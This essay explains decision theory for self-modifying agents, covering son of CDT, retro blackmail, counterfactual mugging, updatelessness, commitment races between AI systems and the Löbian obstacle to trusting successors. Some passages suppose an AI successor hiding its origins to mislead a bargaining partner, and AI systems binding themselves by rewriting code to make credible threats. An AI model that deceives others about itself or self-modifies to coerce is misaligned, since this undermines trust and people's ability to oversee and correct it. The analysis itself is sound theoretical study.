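| Refuse to pay | He keeps the virus back; no loss | Loses $150 million if he releases it |
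| Pay | He releases it; loses $100 million | Loses $100 million if he releases it |

The agent reasons causally, so it assumes that rewriting itself cannot change what the researcher, who reads its original code, will do. If r is the probability that he releases the virus, a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $150 million × r, and a policy of paying has an expected cost of $100 million × r. A patch that made the agent refuse would therefore look like an expected loss of $50 million × r, so the agent leaves it out. The researcher deduces this from the original code, so he releases the virus and the rewritten agent pays.

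Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent would decline the patch even if it had the chance to adopt it before the researcher obtained the original code, because he would still obtain the code from before the change, perhaps from a backup.

The agent might even pay to avoid the patch. How much it would pay depends on how likely it thinks the instance of itself in the researcher's prediction is to decline the patch too. Soares and Fallenstein say that the agent can consistently put this probability at 1, depending on how it draws its causal graph. It then expects the patch to cost it $50 million, and would pay $49 million to avoid it. It would then pay the blackmailer $100 million, losing $149 million in all, while an agent that accepted the patch would lose nothing.

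The successor can also be unsure which code the blackmailer read. Suppose he read the original with probability q, and the successor is certain that a reader of the original would release the virus. A policy of paying then costs $100 million whichever code he read, and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of q × $150 million, so the successor refuses only if q is below two thirds. In Newcomb's problem, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the predictor read the new code was enough to secure the better outcome. Here the chance that the blackmailer read the new code must exceed one in three, because refusing after he has released the virus costs $150 million.

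All of these calculations assume that the agent knows it is the real one. The 2024 paper *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers a causal decision theorist who thinks it may instead be an entity in the predictor's mind, and examines whether it should think so even if the predictor does not literally simulate it. Suppose an agent facing retro blackmail thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the researcher's simulation. If it is the simulation, accepting the patch causes the researcher to hold the virus back, which saves the original agent $100 million. If it is the real agent, accepting the patch costs at most $50 million. A causal decision theorist who cares about the original agent's money would then accept the patch, and it would have a causal reason to take account of predictions made from its old code.

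This depends on the agent being unable to rule out that it is inside the prediction. If a researcher made his forecast by proving a short theorem about the code, the agent would have little reason to think it might be. Carlsmith (2021) rejects CDT in *Can you control the past?*, partly because he doesn't think uncertainty about who the agent is, or where its algorithm is running, can save it.

### The 7am formula and its critics

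Logical decision theory (LDT) is the family that includes timeless and functional decision theory. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates son of CDT with an agent that starts out with CDT, gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am, and meets a predictor at 9am. The successor takes one box if the predictor scanned the agent at 8am, but both boxes if she scanned it at 6am. She has no less information in the second case, since she foresees the rewrite from the 6am scan and expects to meet exactly the same program at 9am.

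On this account the successor follows "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am". According to Arbital, it therefore cooperates with a clone made after 7am and defects against one made before, although the earlier clone also rewrites itself at 7am and ends up with the same decision rule. In Carlsmith's version of the twins' game, each twin can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Twins copied at 8am get $1,000,000 each, while twins copied at 6am get only $1,000 each.

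A causal decision theorist choosing a successor counts only the earnings that the choice causes. At 7am the 6am scan is in the past. If the predictor will work from that scan alone, box B is equally likely to be full whichever successor the agent builds, and one that always follows LDT gives up $1,000. Some readers have objected that a causal decision theorist would build whichever successor earns the most, and that an agent that always followed LDT would get the million from the 6am predictor too. They are right about what such an agent would earn, but building it at 7am would not cause box B to be full.

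The objector may be imagining that the predictor notices the new agent and revises her forecast. Her forecast would then causally depend on the rewrite, and son of CDT would take one box too. Even a small chance of revision is enough, because if she checks her forecast against the new code with probability c, one-boxing gains an expected c × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so son of CDT takes one box whenever c exceeds one in a thousand.

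In the formula, "after 7am" must mean that the prediction depends causally on the rewrite, not just that it comes later by the clock. A predictor four light years away might have received the original code long ago and make her forecast one year after the rewrite. No signal from the rewrite can have reached her, so the successor treats her forecast as fixed. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds may disagree about whether the rewrite or the forecast came first. If she instead waits five years and reads a broadcast of the new code before forecasting, the successor takes one box.

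The successor can treat two predictors differently even if they make the same forecast at the same time. One predictor took a snapshot of the agent at 6:59 and deduced how it would rewrite itself and what it would then do. The other watched the successor at work from 8am. At 9am both forecast that the successor will take one box if it believes that its choice affects the prediction. If it knows which predictor it is facing, it takes one box from the observer but both from the one who used the snapshot. Similarly, if a stranger writes a program at 9am that happens to be identical to the successor, the two will choose alike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and LDT recommends cooperating. Son of CDT defects because the rewrite did not cause the similarity.

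Predictions can also depend on only part of an agent. Nate Soares describes a predictor who can't foresee what picture a person will draw but can foresee whether he will take one box. Someone who has settled on a decision rule may be predictable in this way, because the predictor needs to follow only that rule. A reader responding to Soares considers a person still wavering between CDT and LDT. The predictor knows what each theory recommends but can neither foresee nor observe which one he will adopt. Adopting LDT cannot improve her forecast, so he has no incentive to become someone who takes one box from her. The reader thinks he would instead become whatever successor is favoured by his present, undecided way of choosing, and that this successor may well act differently from an LDT agent that ignores its own history.

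The formula also applies only to the successor of an agent that expects its payoffs to depend just on what it chooses, so it doesn't cover the alphabetical chooser in Yudkowsky's example.

### Son of EDT

An evidential decision theorist also has reasons to rewrite itself, but its successor treats old predictions differently. The agent judges each rule by what it would learn from having chosen that rule. In the old-code graph, the rule D\* and the prediction P have a common cause in the source code S, so installing a one-boxing rule gives the agent evidence about its source code, and therefore about what a reader of that code predicted. If a perfect predictor scanned the agent at 6am, installing a one-boxing successor at 7am is worth $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for a two-boxing one. In retro blackmail, accepting the patch is evidence that the researcher foresaw a refusal and didn't release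 the virus. The agent expects to lose nothing if it accepts the patch and $100 million if it doesn't.

*Smoking Lesion Steelman*, an essay on the choice between the two theories, uses the name "updateless EDT" for the policy that an evidential decision theorist would choose as soon as it came into existence. MacDermott and colleagues find that this policy takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a twin, as functional decision theory does. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for that theory. It requires only observed correlations between agents' rules and their results.

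The predictions that son of EDT takes into account are limited by what the agent already knew when it rewrote itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's evidential blackmail case, this makes a difference of about $100 million. The agent believes there is a 0.4% chance that a company it has invested in is about to suffer a scandal, which would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there will be a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay him $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would not pay. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

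An evidential decision theorist that has received the message pays. If it pays, it can conclude that there is no scandal, and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, it can conclude that there is one, and it loses $150 million. It would also decline a patch offered after receiving the message that would make it refuse, because accepting the patch would let it conclude that there is a scandal.

Before the message arrives, neither policy is evidence about the scandal. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of 0.004 × $150 million, or $600,000. A policy of paying has the same expected cost plus 0.996 × $100 million, for a total of $100.2 million. An evidential decision theorist who can rewrite itself at this stage therefore rewrites itself into an agent that refuses. Son of CDT refuses at either stage, because paying never affects whether there is a scandal.

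Son of EDT can also go wrong however early the rewrite takes place. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes a factory that builds equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoking is worth 10 to one kind and −1 to the other. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes, and each robot counts its own destruction as a loss of 100. The part of a robot that forms beliefs can learn about the robot's preferences only from what the robot does. Evidential robots that like smoking almost always abstain, because smoking would be a sign that the hunter is coming. Causal ones smoke and are better off by 10 whatever happens. Choosing a policy at the outset makes no difference, because smoking would be the same bad sign at any earlier point.

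The essay concedes that nobody should design robots like these. MacDermott and colleagues also note that updateless EDT seems to differ from functional decision theory only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined. The evidence against son of EDT is therefore weaker than the evidence retro blackmail provides against son of CDT, because retro blackmail requires nothing stranger than a stolen backup and a good predictor.

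### Why later descendants keep the same dividing event

Son of CDT can rewrite itself too. According to Arbital's entry, every agent descended from it will treat the same moment as special, when the original causal decision theorist first wrote new code. This is because the successor judges designs for a replacement by the same rule it uses for everything else.

Suppose the first rewrite took place at 7am and the successor is considering a replacement at 9am. If it moved the dividing event from 7am to 9am, the replacement would take both boxes from anyone who had scanned the successor at 8am. The 7am rewrite affected those predictions, so the successor counts them as things its policy controls and expects to lose $999,000 for each such predictor. If it instead moved the dividing event back to 5am, the replacement would take one box from a predictor who scanned the original agent at 6am. The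 successor counts that prediction as fixed, so it sees only the loss of the $1,000 that the replacement would leave behind. It therefore keeps the dividing event at 7am, which is why Son of CDT is reflectively stable in a way that CDT is not.

An unmodified causal decision theorist has no such fixed event, and the set of predictions it treats as fixed keeps growing. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov compares this to a gradual loss of values, because the agent stops caring about anything outside its causal future. The agent can stop the loss by rewriting itself, but this doesn't restore what it has already lost. If it waits from 7am until 9am to make the change, its descendants will take both boxes from anyone who scanned it at 8am, however many times they rewrite themselves afterwards.

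Yudkowsky concludes that self-improvement has several stable end points. CDT develops into son of CDT, not functional decision theory. He compares decision rules with goals, in that an AI system that improves itself will not necessarily acquire every feature its designers would want. His claim fits retro blackmail, where the successor could remove the weakness but sees each repair as a loss.

Yudkowsky also thinks other agents could exploit the weakness in ordinary bargaining. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. As Arbital's introduction explains, an LDT agent playing a causal decision theorist will get $9 in either role if each knows the other's code. The LDT agent refuses to settle for less, and the causal decision theorist takes the remaining dollar because it is better than nothing. Yudkowsky argues that an LDT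 agent could do the same to any descendant of a causal decision theorist. If the LDT agent has worked out from the original code what the descendants will accept, they treat its demand as fixed and give in.

Critics have replied that the successor a causal decision theorist builds depends on whom it expects to meet, so there may be no single son of CDT for a proposer to exploit. The proposer must also know where the successor came from. If it could hide its origins, or persuade her that it had always followed LDT, she might offer more, expecting it to reject a small share. Son of CDT would have a reason to try this, because hiding its origins could cause her to raise her offer. It would not work against a proposer who already had the original code and could recognise its descendants.

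## Which beliefs and how much prior reasoning the rewrite fixes

When a causal decision theorist rewrites itself, it determines which predictions its successor will treat as fixed. It also sets the successor's prior, the probabilities used to compare policies, to whatever it believed when it rewrote itself. The successor keeps using this prior to choose policies, even after learning things that would have changed those probabilities.

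### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) devised a case where this makes a large difference. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement when she tells it the coin has landed tails and asks for the money. The agent will never meet her again.

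At this point CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, because paying costs $100 and neither causes nor indicates any gain. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. If the probability of heads is h, paying is worth $10,100 × h − $100, so it is the better policy whenever h is greater than 1/101.

The hitchhiker who pays his driver is alive because he is someone who pays, but in Nesov's case an agent has to pay only when it gets nothing in return.

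A causal decision theorist that rewrites itself in advance becomes an agent that pays, if the predictor will base her forecast on the new code. As in Newcomb's problem, a small chance of such an offer can be reason enough to do so. If the agent rewrites itself after the coin has landed but before it learns the result, it still gives heads a probability of one half and builds a successor that pays. If it already knows that the coin landed tails, it builds one that refuses. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 0.5 in Nesov's sum comes from. For an agent that has rewritten itself, it is the probability that the original agent gave heads at the time of the rewrite.

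*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an equivalent game that needs no eccentric benefactor, only a second player who is good at reasoning about the first. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own payoff gives him a reason to state his true belief. If Alice draws a low card, she can avoid any loss by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever it is. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing a card costs her 25 cents. The better policy therefore requires her to hide a low card and lose 25 cents that she could have saved.

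### What a fixed prior does with evidence

Despite the name, an updateless agent can respond to any evidence its prior allowed for, because its fixed policy assigns an act to every possible observation. Only the probabilities used to determine the best responses stay the same.

Suppose the predictor's coin is either fair or rigged to land heads only once in 200 tosses, and the agent will see twenty practice tosses before the decisive one. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on tails after those same practice tosses. At the moment of modification, the agent thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or rigged. Its best policy is to pay if at least two practice tosses land heads, and otherwise to refuse. After exactly two heads, the decisive toss has about a 2.5% chance of landing heads, and a policy of paying gains about $151 on average. After only one, the chance is about 0.5%,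 and paying would lose about $48 on average.

Now suppose the agent never considered that the coin might be rigged, so its prior contains only the fair coin. It would then see twenty tails in a row as a one-in-a-million coincidence with no bearing on the next toss, and its best policy is to pay regardless of the practice tosses. If the coin is in fact rigged, the successor loses $49.50 on average each time it takes part. The successor may later hear of rigged coins and become convinced that this is one, but it will still pay, because it judges its policy by the old prior.

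In this example, giving too little weight to the possibility that the coin is rigged does less harm than leaving it out. If the agent had given that possibility one chance in a thousand, it would still have refused after twenty tails.

The agent also has no reason to avoid watching the practice tosses. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains why in discussing people who carry out the plan they judged best at the start. These people can use information that arrives before a decision or ignore it, so it only adds to the strategies available to them.

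*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) contrasts decision makers who start from a prior with those who plan for the worst case. A worst-case planner can also act as if it had a prior, but this "least favorable prior" depends on the problem and on the available decision rules, so a worst-case planner that rewrote itself would have no single set of beliefs to pass on.

More evidence does not always make up for a badly weighted prior. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to any agent that would have refused to pay Nesov's predictor. If an agent will meet one of the two, and its prior gives No-mega a probability of n, a policy of paying is worth (1 − n) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth n × $10,000, so paying is better only if n is below about a third. An agent that chose its policy after meeting Nesov's predictor,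 but before the coin toss, could ignore No-mega. A successor that fixed its prior earlier still counts what No-mega would have paid it, so if that prior gave No-mega too much weight, the successor will refuse to pay even when it can see that it has met Nesov's predictor instead.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory), from 2024, makes the problem more general. He imagines an agent whose prior gave it a 50% chance of ending up in "Lizard World", where the inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to update in the usual way. The agent finds itself on Earth, but it still refuses to pay Nesov's predictor if the lizards' reward would have been more than $4,950. If its prior gave Lizard World only one chance in a million, the reward would have to be almost $5 billion, but a broad prior contains many strange worlds, some with enormous rewards. Demski's difficulty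 is that an agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in, but if it is also updateless, the worlds it has ruled out can still influence what it does.

### Facts the agent could work out for itself

The predictor could use a distant binary digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is 0, she asks the agent for $100, and if it is 1, she pays the agent $10,000 provided the agent would have paid on 0. Suppose the agent knows that she did not pick this digit because of its value. Until the agent calculates the digit, it thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as before. Once it has calculated that the digit is 0, it would rather refuse.

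Standard theories of rational choice do not allow for this change of mind. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) points out that they assume an agent can perform every relevant computation and so knows every relevant mathematical truth. Such an agent would never have given the digit even odds. A real agent might, but those odds are hard to keep fixed. The predictor can hide a coin from the agent, but the agent might compute the digit of π while looking for its best policy.

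Scott Garrabrant's solution is to limit the computing power of the part of the agent that chooses the policy, so that this part takes account only of what it can compute within the limit. The policy specifies an action for each possible result of harder computations. A table of results and actions could represent the policy, but so could a single program that computes the results itself and outputs the matching action. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a program to run when more computing power is available.

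A bounded agent that rewrites itself makes the same choice. Suppose an agent can compute for only a minute today but will have far more computing power next year. Today it chooses the program it will run then, based on what it can work out in that minute. If the digit takes an hour to compute, the agent gives the digit even odds and installs a program that pays. Next year the agent may compute the digit and use it for other purposes, but it still pays the $100 when the digit is 0. Garrabrant concludes that if an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself, its logically updateless version is the same thing as its "son".

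This equivalence holds whatever rule the bounded agent uses to choose the program. Son of CDT and son of EDT are both logically updateless in Garrabrant's sense, although they treat old predictions differently. Garrabrant does not see this as a reason to design agents by specifying their parents. He finds such descriptions opaque, because predicting what the son will do requires working out what the parent would build.

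In *Doubts about Updatelessness*, Appel questions whether a predictor can say what an agent would have done if a digit of π had been different. An advanced agent may compute π in many ways, some of them hard to recognise. To simulate the agent in a world where the digit is 0, the predictor has to alter some of these computations, and the result depends on which ones she finds.

Suppose the digit is really 1, and two agents both know this. The first agent's computations are too obscure for the predictor to alter, so in her simulation it still thinks the digit is 1. It expects to win the prize, so it readily adopts a policy of paying on 0. She does alter the second agent's computations, so in her simulation it thinks the digit is 0 and refuses to pay. In reality, only the first agent gets the prize, because the two calculate differently. Appel therefore considers the problem unfair. It also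 falls outside Yudkowsky's class of decision-determined problems, in which payoffs don't depend on how an agent reasons. Appel suspects that logical updatelessness has more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about mathematically impossible worlds.

### How long to think before committing

An agent that is about to rewrite itself must decide what to find out first. Appel describes a smaller version of the mugging, in which the predictor pays $2 if a bit is 1 and the agent would have paid her $1 had the bit been 0. The agent can first look at an auxiliary bit, which matches the decisive bit 75% of the time. Both bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

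| What the agent learns before fixing its policy | What it then does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pays if the decisive bit is 0 | $0.50 |
| The auxiliary bit | Pays on 0 only if the auxiliary bit is 1 | $0.625 |
| The decisive bit | Refuses if it is 0 | $0 |

The last row assumes that the predictor foresees that the agent would have looked at the decisive bit and refused. The second assumes that the predictor holds the auxiliary bit fixed when she considers what the agent would have done if the decisive bit had been 0. In general, Appel advises learning everything the predictor holds fixed in this way, and then choosing a policy for the rest.

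This is hard to follow for mathematical facts, because an agent that is still thinking does not know what it is about to discover. Wei Dai described the dilemma in a comment on Garrabrant's argument. If the initial decision process has too little time, its estimates of mathematical facts may be so noisy that it makes a terrible decision. If it has too much time, it may learn facts it would have done better not to condition on, and so lose when it bargains with agents that can predict it.

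Several developers of AI systems would face the same dilemma at once. Dai expected each to give its system less time to reason than would otherwise be best, so that the system could commit before the others and avoid taking their commitments into account. He wanted to avoid this arms race but did not know how. One participant in the discussion proposed treating the amount of initial reasoning as an adjustable setting and trying to prove that the agent does well if the setting is high enough, but admitted that this wouldn't solve the problem.

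Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes the same pressure in the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 0 if he goes straight and the other swerves, −1 if he swerves and the other goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then does better to swerve than to crash. Kokotajlo argues that agents who look only at the consequences of their present options are both "bullies", who threaten others likely to give in, and "cowards", who give in to commitments they have learned about. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.

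In Kokotajlo's account, the order in which agents learn about each other matters more than clock time. An agent that works out what its rival will commit to is in the same position as one that has seen the commitment. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so these agents have a strong incentive to do it early, when they know little. But in a game of Chicken, two drivers crash if both throw out their steering wheels before looking at each other.

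Kokotajlo also describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. Suppose they have 100 units of energy to divide, and the second system can use no more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received, about 67 for the first system and 33 for the second. If the first system is committed to Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, their demands add up to 117, so each regards the other as a bully and they fight.

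One objection is that intelligent systems would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all be better off if they all thought longer, but each has a reason to commit before it has thought enough. Another objection is that costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI system could bind itself simply by changing its code, which would make its threats more credible than a person's, and that some systems might be hard to retaliate against. He was not certain the problem would be serious. He had once resolved to be updateless, and was later glad he had been unable to bind himself to it.

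*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, disputes the time pressure. It argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes if it commits before simulating its rival, and that each side should limit the damage if their commitments conflict. For example, if two agents each claimed 51% of a pie, each might destroy part of the other's share in proportion to the overlap. Under the essay's rules, each would end up with 47%, which is better than all-out war. Within days, however, its author reported a flaw that might be fatal. An agent could gain by making an exception for rivals that had committed without knowing about the exception. But if agents made such exceptions, committing without thinking might again be a winning strategy.

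Agents can also make their commitments conditional on each other's. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that no unconditional commitment by one player can bring about mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each player instead commits to cooperating on condition that the other makes a matching commitment, mutual cooperation can be stable. But the players must reveal their commitments or source code, which may be impractical, and their implementations may be incompatible.

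### Commitments that new ideas can reopen

An agent that suspects its prior is incomplete could build a successor that can revise it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) defines two ways of handling a possibility the agent had not conceived of when it made its commitment. A closed-minded agent keeps its original policy, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the possibility. It then follows the best policy by that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. Revising the prior in this way differs from ordinary updating, which changes the probabilities of possibilities already in the prior.

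They illustrate the difference with a game of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor who moves first. She sees his move before she makes hers. An ordinary predictor goes straight if he foresees that she would respond by swerving, but swerves if he foresees that she would go straight regardless. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight. With the payoffs above, Alice gets the following:

| Alice's response if he goes straight | Ordinary predictor | Crazy predictor |
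|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0, because he swerves | −10 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 |

If c is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, going straight is worth −10c and swerving is worth −1, so Alice should plan to swerve if c is above one tenth. But suppose she has never thought of crazy predictors and commits to going straight. The predictor unexpectedly goes straight too, and she realizes he may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her commitment and crashes. If she is open-minded and decides her prior for crazy predictors should have been one half, she swerves. If she decides it should have been one twentieth, she still goes straight, although she can see that a crash is coming. An open-minded agent is still updateless because it judges its policy from the start of the game.

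An ordinary predictor can take advantage of this. If he knows that Alice will settle on a probability above one tenth, he can go straight to make her think of crazy predictors, and she will swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 from him. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can both always avoid such exploitation and always choose the best policy by the revised prior. They also define a rule that revises the policy only if the revision does not leave the agent open to exploitation. If Alice followed it, she would keep going straight, which is worth −5 on average if half of all predictors are crazy. Macé and colleagues prefer the rule that sometimes lets her be exploited.

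A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and his colleagues replied that an agent that changes its policy in this way loses no expected value, judged by its revised prior. An open-minded agent may still want to become closed-minded, so open-minded agents are not always reflectively stable. Macé and his colleagues suggest that an agent might make this change to save computing power, to guard against acquiring beliefs it does not now endorse, or because others can predict a fixed policy more easily.

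One of the three later explained in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that they also meant to allow revisions from thinking about how to set priors. This could help the agent who worries too much about Lizard World, since it had already thought of the lizards but gave them too much weight.

Demski considers a repeated version of the mugging, in which the predictor comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, she would have paid the agent $10,000 every week instead. By the original prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski suggests that the agent might eventually have to accept that the coin landed tails. His "Eventual Learning" condition requires an agent to choose its policy using a prior that incorporates each observation after a delay. If the delay were always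 a year, the agent would pay about $5,200 and then stop.

Demski considers the obvious objection that an agent that expects to update has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it won't. He replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would keep its own rule either. He also disputes that an agent must always trust its prior. Suppose people designing an AI system cannot tell which of two priors represents their own beliefs, and a policy based on an even mixture of the two would be catastrophic according to one of them. They would want the system to find out which prior is theirs, if it could, and act on it. Demski thinks people are in a similar position with the priors they ought to have. He does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and he leaves open when an agent should update.

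### Soto and Yudkowsky on learning and strategic advantage

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on these problems, argued in 2024 that no rule can avoid the conflict entirely. An agent that bases its actions on a fact can choose better, but others may exploit that dependence. In Chicken, a driver who swerves whenever the other goes straight will avoid a crash, but he lets the other driver decide what he does. If he commits to going straight, he can no longer respond to what he learns.

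Soto argues that if the agent learned everything before deciding which facts to use, that decision would depend on the facts too, so others could exploit it. If the agent decides beforehand, it has to judge which facts will be useful before it knows them. This is easy if it knows exactly which situations it will face. For example, an agent that needs a digit of π only for a quiz show can plan to compute it there and ignore it everywhere else. But an agent usually can't foresee all the uses of a fact, or all the ways others might exploit its knowledge of that fact.

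In his original essay, Soto described updateless agents as scared of learning. Yudkowsky replied that he did not recognise this as updatelessness. On his view, an updateless agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it would need to stay ignorant only if some perverse agent punished it for having learned something, even though doing so would leave the punisher worse off.

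Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, and called his own talk of fear a caricature. But he said the agent must still decide in advance which information its actions should depend on, and that this choice depends on its prior. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt conflicting policies. He had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would arrive at beliefs that let them coordinate, and he put the chance that most would settle on the same degree of updatelessness below 50%.

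Yudkowsky's reply holds for the agent that watches the practice tosses, because its policy can make good use of the results. It does not settle the case where two agents must each choose a policy that takes account of the other's. If each starts out believing that the other will probably back down, both may go straight, even though each chose the best policy according to its own prior.

Another participant in the discussion proposed a compromise, in which an agent updates on the results of its own computations but not on what it observes. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still pay in Nesov's original case. It would refuse to pay when the predictor used a digit of π that the agent had already computed, but he doubted that such cases would be common. Soto replied that the compromise also depends on other agents, who might not give up the advantage of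 committing before they do the calculation.

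## Whether an agent can recognise and trust a better reasoner as its successor

A causal decision theorist that rewrites itself to take one box in Newcomb's problem knows what its successor will do there, so it can work out what the rewrite is worth. An agent that wants a successor who reasons better in general can't foresee everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would already reason as well as the successor. It therefore has to judge the successor's design on general grounds.

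*Embedded Agency* compares an agent that trusts a better reasoner as its successor to a driver visiting a new city. The driver plans the route in advance but trusts his future self to handle the details. Researchers call this kind of trust Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

Standard decision theory does not model trust in a better reasoner, because it assumes unlimited computing power, and an agent with unlimited computing power that knows its successor will follow the best policy also knows what that policy is. The number of policies grows too quickly for a real agent to list them all. With ten possible observations and two acts for each, there are 1,024 policies, and with a hundred observations there are more than 10^30. To find the best policy before it has its successor's computing power, the agent would have to search them with its own.

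### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program deals with the outside world by whatever method its designers first gave it, while another part searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its own code, what the designers know about its environment, and its utility, which is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It continues until it finds a proof of a statement of this form:

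expected utility of switching to the new program now > expected utility of continuing with the present one

The machine then switches. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof search.

The value of continuing with the present program includes the value of any better rewrite the machine would find later, because the present program keeps searching. Suppose the machine expects 100 units of reward if it never changes, and 110 if it adopts a certain rewrite now. If waiting a little would lead it to a rewrite worth 120, and adopting the first would rule that out, no sound proof can show that switching now is better. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms.

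If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, however, the machine can validly prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement. It will also miss some real improvements. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and even provable improvements may have proofs too long to find in time, so a Gödel machine could never change its original code at all.

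Some recent self-improving programs rely on tests instead. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, examines coding agents that edit their own code. Developers let each agent produce a family tree of modified versions and favour those that score best on programming benchmarks. Wang and colleagues find that a version's score is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement, so an agent that picks the highest scorer as its successor may pass over a version whose descendants would improve more. They therefore consider a version together with all its descendants, a group biologists call a clade.

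### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that relies on proof has trouble approving a successor even if it has unlimited time to search. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it builds successors that share its important properties, as one tile repeats across a floor. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum for such research, explains that when an agent relies on proof, trusting a successor means being able to prove that the successor's conclusions will be true.

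Suppose a program controls a reactor, and let G be the statement that the reactor stays safe. The program uses a proof system T, which includes ordinary arithmetic. It takes an action b only if it has proved in T that G will hold if it does b, written b → G. Now suppose it is to hand control to a faster program that follows the same rule and also uses T.

Write □P for "T proves P". By examining the successor's code, the original program can establish that if the successor does b, then □(b → G). But it needs to know that the reactor will be safe, not just that the successor will have a proof of this. To get from one to the other, it needs

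□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every act b that the successor might choose. This looks harmless, since it says only that T is right whenever it proves that an act is safe. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, stands in the way:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and we add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system then proves that T does not prove P. But T does not prove P exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. Assuming that P is false therefore leads to a contradiction in T, so T proves P.

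In the reactor's case, P is the statement b → G. The original program can prove that T is right about an act only if T already proves that the act is safe. The program could therefore approve the successor for every act it might choose only if T proved that every act is safe, including draining the coolant. The program could instead check the successor's acts one by one, but it would then do all the reasoning it was meant to delegate.

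This doesn't show that T is unreliable. The program acts on proofs in T all the time, and each may be sound, but it can't prove in general that its successor's results will be sound too.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is to give the original program T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses T alone. Each successor may be faster than the program that approved it, but its logical system must be weaker. If the designers stack ten such axioms on top of T, the program can hand over ten times before its descendants are back to T.

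A commenter on Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) suggested that a program could check its successor's procedure instead of proving that the successor's acts will be safe. It would only have to prove that the successor will perform no act without a proof in T that the act is safe, and will build no program that lacks these restrictions. The commenter recognised that no program in the line could then improve its basic logic. The proposal also changes the standard for approval, since the original program would approve a successor without a proof that what it does will be safe.

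An agent could also trust its successors without proof, but this leads to the procrastination paradox. Imagine an agent that must press a button once, on any day it likes, and would rather not do it today. Each day it trusts tomorrow's self to make sure the button gets pressed, so it puts the task off and never presses it. *Embedded Agency* describes the search for a solution as a narrow path between this paradox and the Löbian obstacle. It reports successes only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any result above a threshold instead of seeking the best.

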